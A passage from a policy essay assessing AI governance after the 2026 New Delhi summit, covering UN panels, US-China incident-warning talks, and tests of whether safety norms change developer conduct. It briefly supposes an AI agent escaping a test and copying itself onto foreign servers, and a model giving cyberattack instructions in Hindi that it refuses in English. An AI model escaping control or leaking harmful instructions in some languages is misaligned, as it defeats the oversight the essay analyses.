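Critics think India gave up too much. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors discussed risks such as loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. Digital Watch describes one such discussion, at which the head of the OECD, Mathias Cormann, said that governments and companies should occasionally pause to test and audit AI, and that he wanted coordinated reporting of incidents.

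A norm survives reframing only if the new wording commits signatories to roughly what the old wording did. If the signatories had agreed to test "trusted" AI for its ability to help build a biological weapon, India would have changed the norm's label but kept its substance. The passage on secure and trusted AI contains no comparable commitment, so the critics are right about frontier risk.

Critics of the New Delhi text overstate the loss if they mean that India dropped binding duties, because at Bletchley governments only encouraged developers to act, and China never accepted the more specific language from Seoul. The New Delhi text does omit a joint admission by Washington and Beijing that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, which is less than a binding duty but still valuable. Diplomats can still cite the Bletchley declaration, but it dates from before Trump's return to office.

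It is also uncertain whether India gave up safety language to win the American signature. The timing rules out a last-minute trade. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on February 10, nine days before the leaders met, already has the same passage on security. Washington could have objected to an earlier draft, but India had been planning for months to hold a summit about development rather than frontier risk, which many poorer countries wanted. Britain had complained that the Paris statement did too little about national security. Most likely, India, the United States and many developing countries wanted much the same text for different reasons.

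A different host might not have done better. Kratsios told the summit that the United States rejected centralised oversight of AI, so any host in 2026 would probably have had to choose between stronger safety language and an American signature. The Biden administration had been willing to sign stronger safety language at Bletchley, which suggests that a change of government in Washington can matter more than the host's skill.

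In *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found that none used the language of race or rivalry about AI. India's 2023 presidency kept to this pattern despite the war in Ukraine. Turobov argues that such texts give governments shared reference points to return to when tensions ease, which is a reason to value even bland agreement.

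This may be true, but it is hard to test because diplomats seldom describe each other as rivals in a joint communiqué, whatever they think. The United States also imposed its chip controls on China during the period he covers, despite the cooperative wording.

### The United Nations route

The United Nations offers a way to bring the two powers together without relying on any one middle power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two new UN bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and was open to all 193 member states.

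In its first report, the panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also finds that the amount of software work AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, the agents' capacity would grow roughly three- to sixfold before the Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027. The panel warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

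Washington sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. China supports a central role for the UN, though it is building WAICO. In the same week, at a separate UN-backed summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The offer is more practical than most summit declarations, but no American developer or agency is known to have accepted it.

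The UN route has therefore produced shared evidence about safety but no obligation, and American resistance is not the only obstacle. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. India's agenda in New Delhi was close to what most governments say they want.

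The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, while the panel's mandate lasts three years. If the panel's evidence persuades anyone in Washington or Beijing, it will be hard to credit a particular country, partly because the same experts contribute to several international efforts. Bengio, for example, also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

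The two powers have sometimes agreed on AI without any known go-between. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru during the November 2024 APEC summit and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Peru is not known to have had any part in the agreement beyond hosting. The rule is narrow, but far more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration.

Progress was slower after Trump returned to office. He and Xi dealt mainly with trade when they met in South Korea in October 2025. Their May 2026 meeting in Beijing is not known to have produced a safety obligation either.

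The clearest movement came in September 2026, when American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. On the same day, Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported the plan for a dialogue. Within a week the two sides had agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November, and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

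Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) calls this an "emergency incident communication channel". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on November 17 that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

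Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and began copying itself onto American servers. For the channel to help, the company would have to tell its government quickly, officials in Beijing would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, and someone in Washington would have to receive the warning within hours and believe it. Because each warning would reveal a failure to a rival, the channel might go unused, but a real warning would be good evidence of a norm.

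These talks are evidence against the idea that the United States and China need a middle power to bring them together. The two countries reached a plan for incident warnings with no known broker, and it goes further on safety than the declaration India spent months preparing. Summits might have made officials more familiar with the subject, but fear of an accident is a simpler explanation for the plan.

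A go-between could still be useful if direct contact broke down. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and a dialogue that grew out of trade negotiations could likewise be suspended in the next tariff dispute. On November 16, China's foreign ministry said it was in contact with Washington about a possible summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026), so relations were fairly good then.

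The two sides also lack a common definition of a serious incident, which a third party could draft. The OECD has some relevant experience, since 25 organisations in nine countries have reported on their safety practices under a G7 code of conduct. Singapore has worked with researchers from both powers. India would be an awkward choice for Beijing because the two countries have a border dispute and India belongs to Pax Silica.

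### What would count as changed conduct

Both powers endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it fails the first of the three tests because no American or Chinese act would clearly breach it. India does much better on the second test, since it set the agenda, hosted the meeting and secured agreement on the text. But it had no safety obligation to relay between the two powers.

On the third test, no developer is known to have delayed a model, admitted an inspector or reported an incident because of the summit. The companies' promise to publish usage statistics is weak evidence of change, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already released such studies in 2025. The promise on languages is newer and offers a better chance to observe an effect.

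Suppose a signatory tested its next model in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, found that the model gave instructions for a cyberattack that it refused to give in English, and postponed the release to fix the fault, even though the delay cost money. If the company had not run such tests before February 2026, and similar developers that had not signed still did not run them, the summit would deserve much of the credit. Internal records or staff statements citing the commitment would strengthen the case. A new policy document, or a test whose result could not affect the release, would not be enough to credit the summit.

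Evidence of norm carrying would also require a Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, to adopt the same test and accept a similar burden, for reasons traceable to the summit and not only to an order from Beijing.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Singh and colleagues suggest that it could start discussions on an international institution to audit models, along the lines of CERN, the European physics laboratory. A smaller first step would be to ask American and Chinese companies to run one agreed test before their next major release and publish the result by a fixed date. Outsiders could then see which companies had complied, as they could when Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline.
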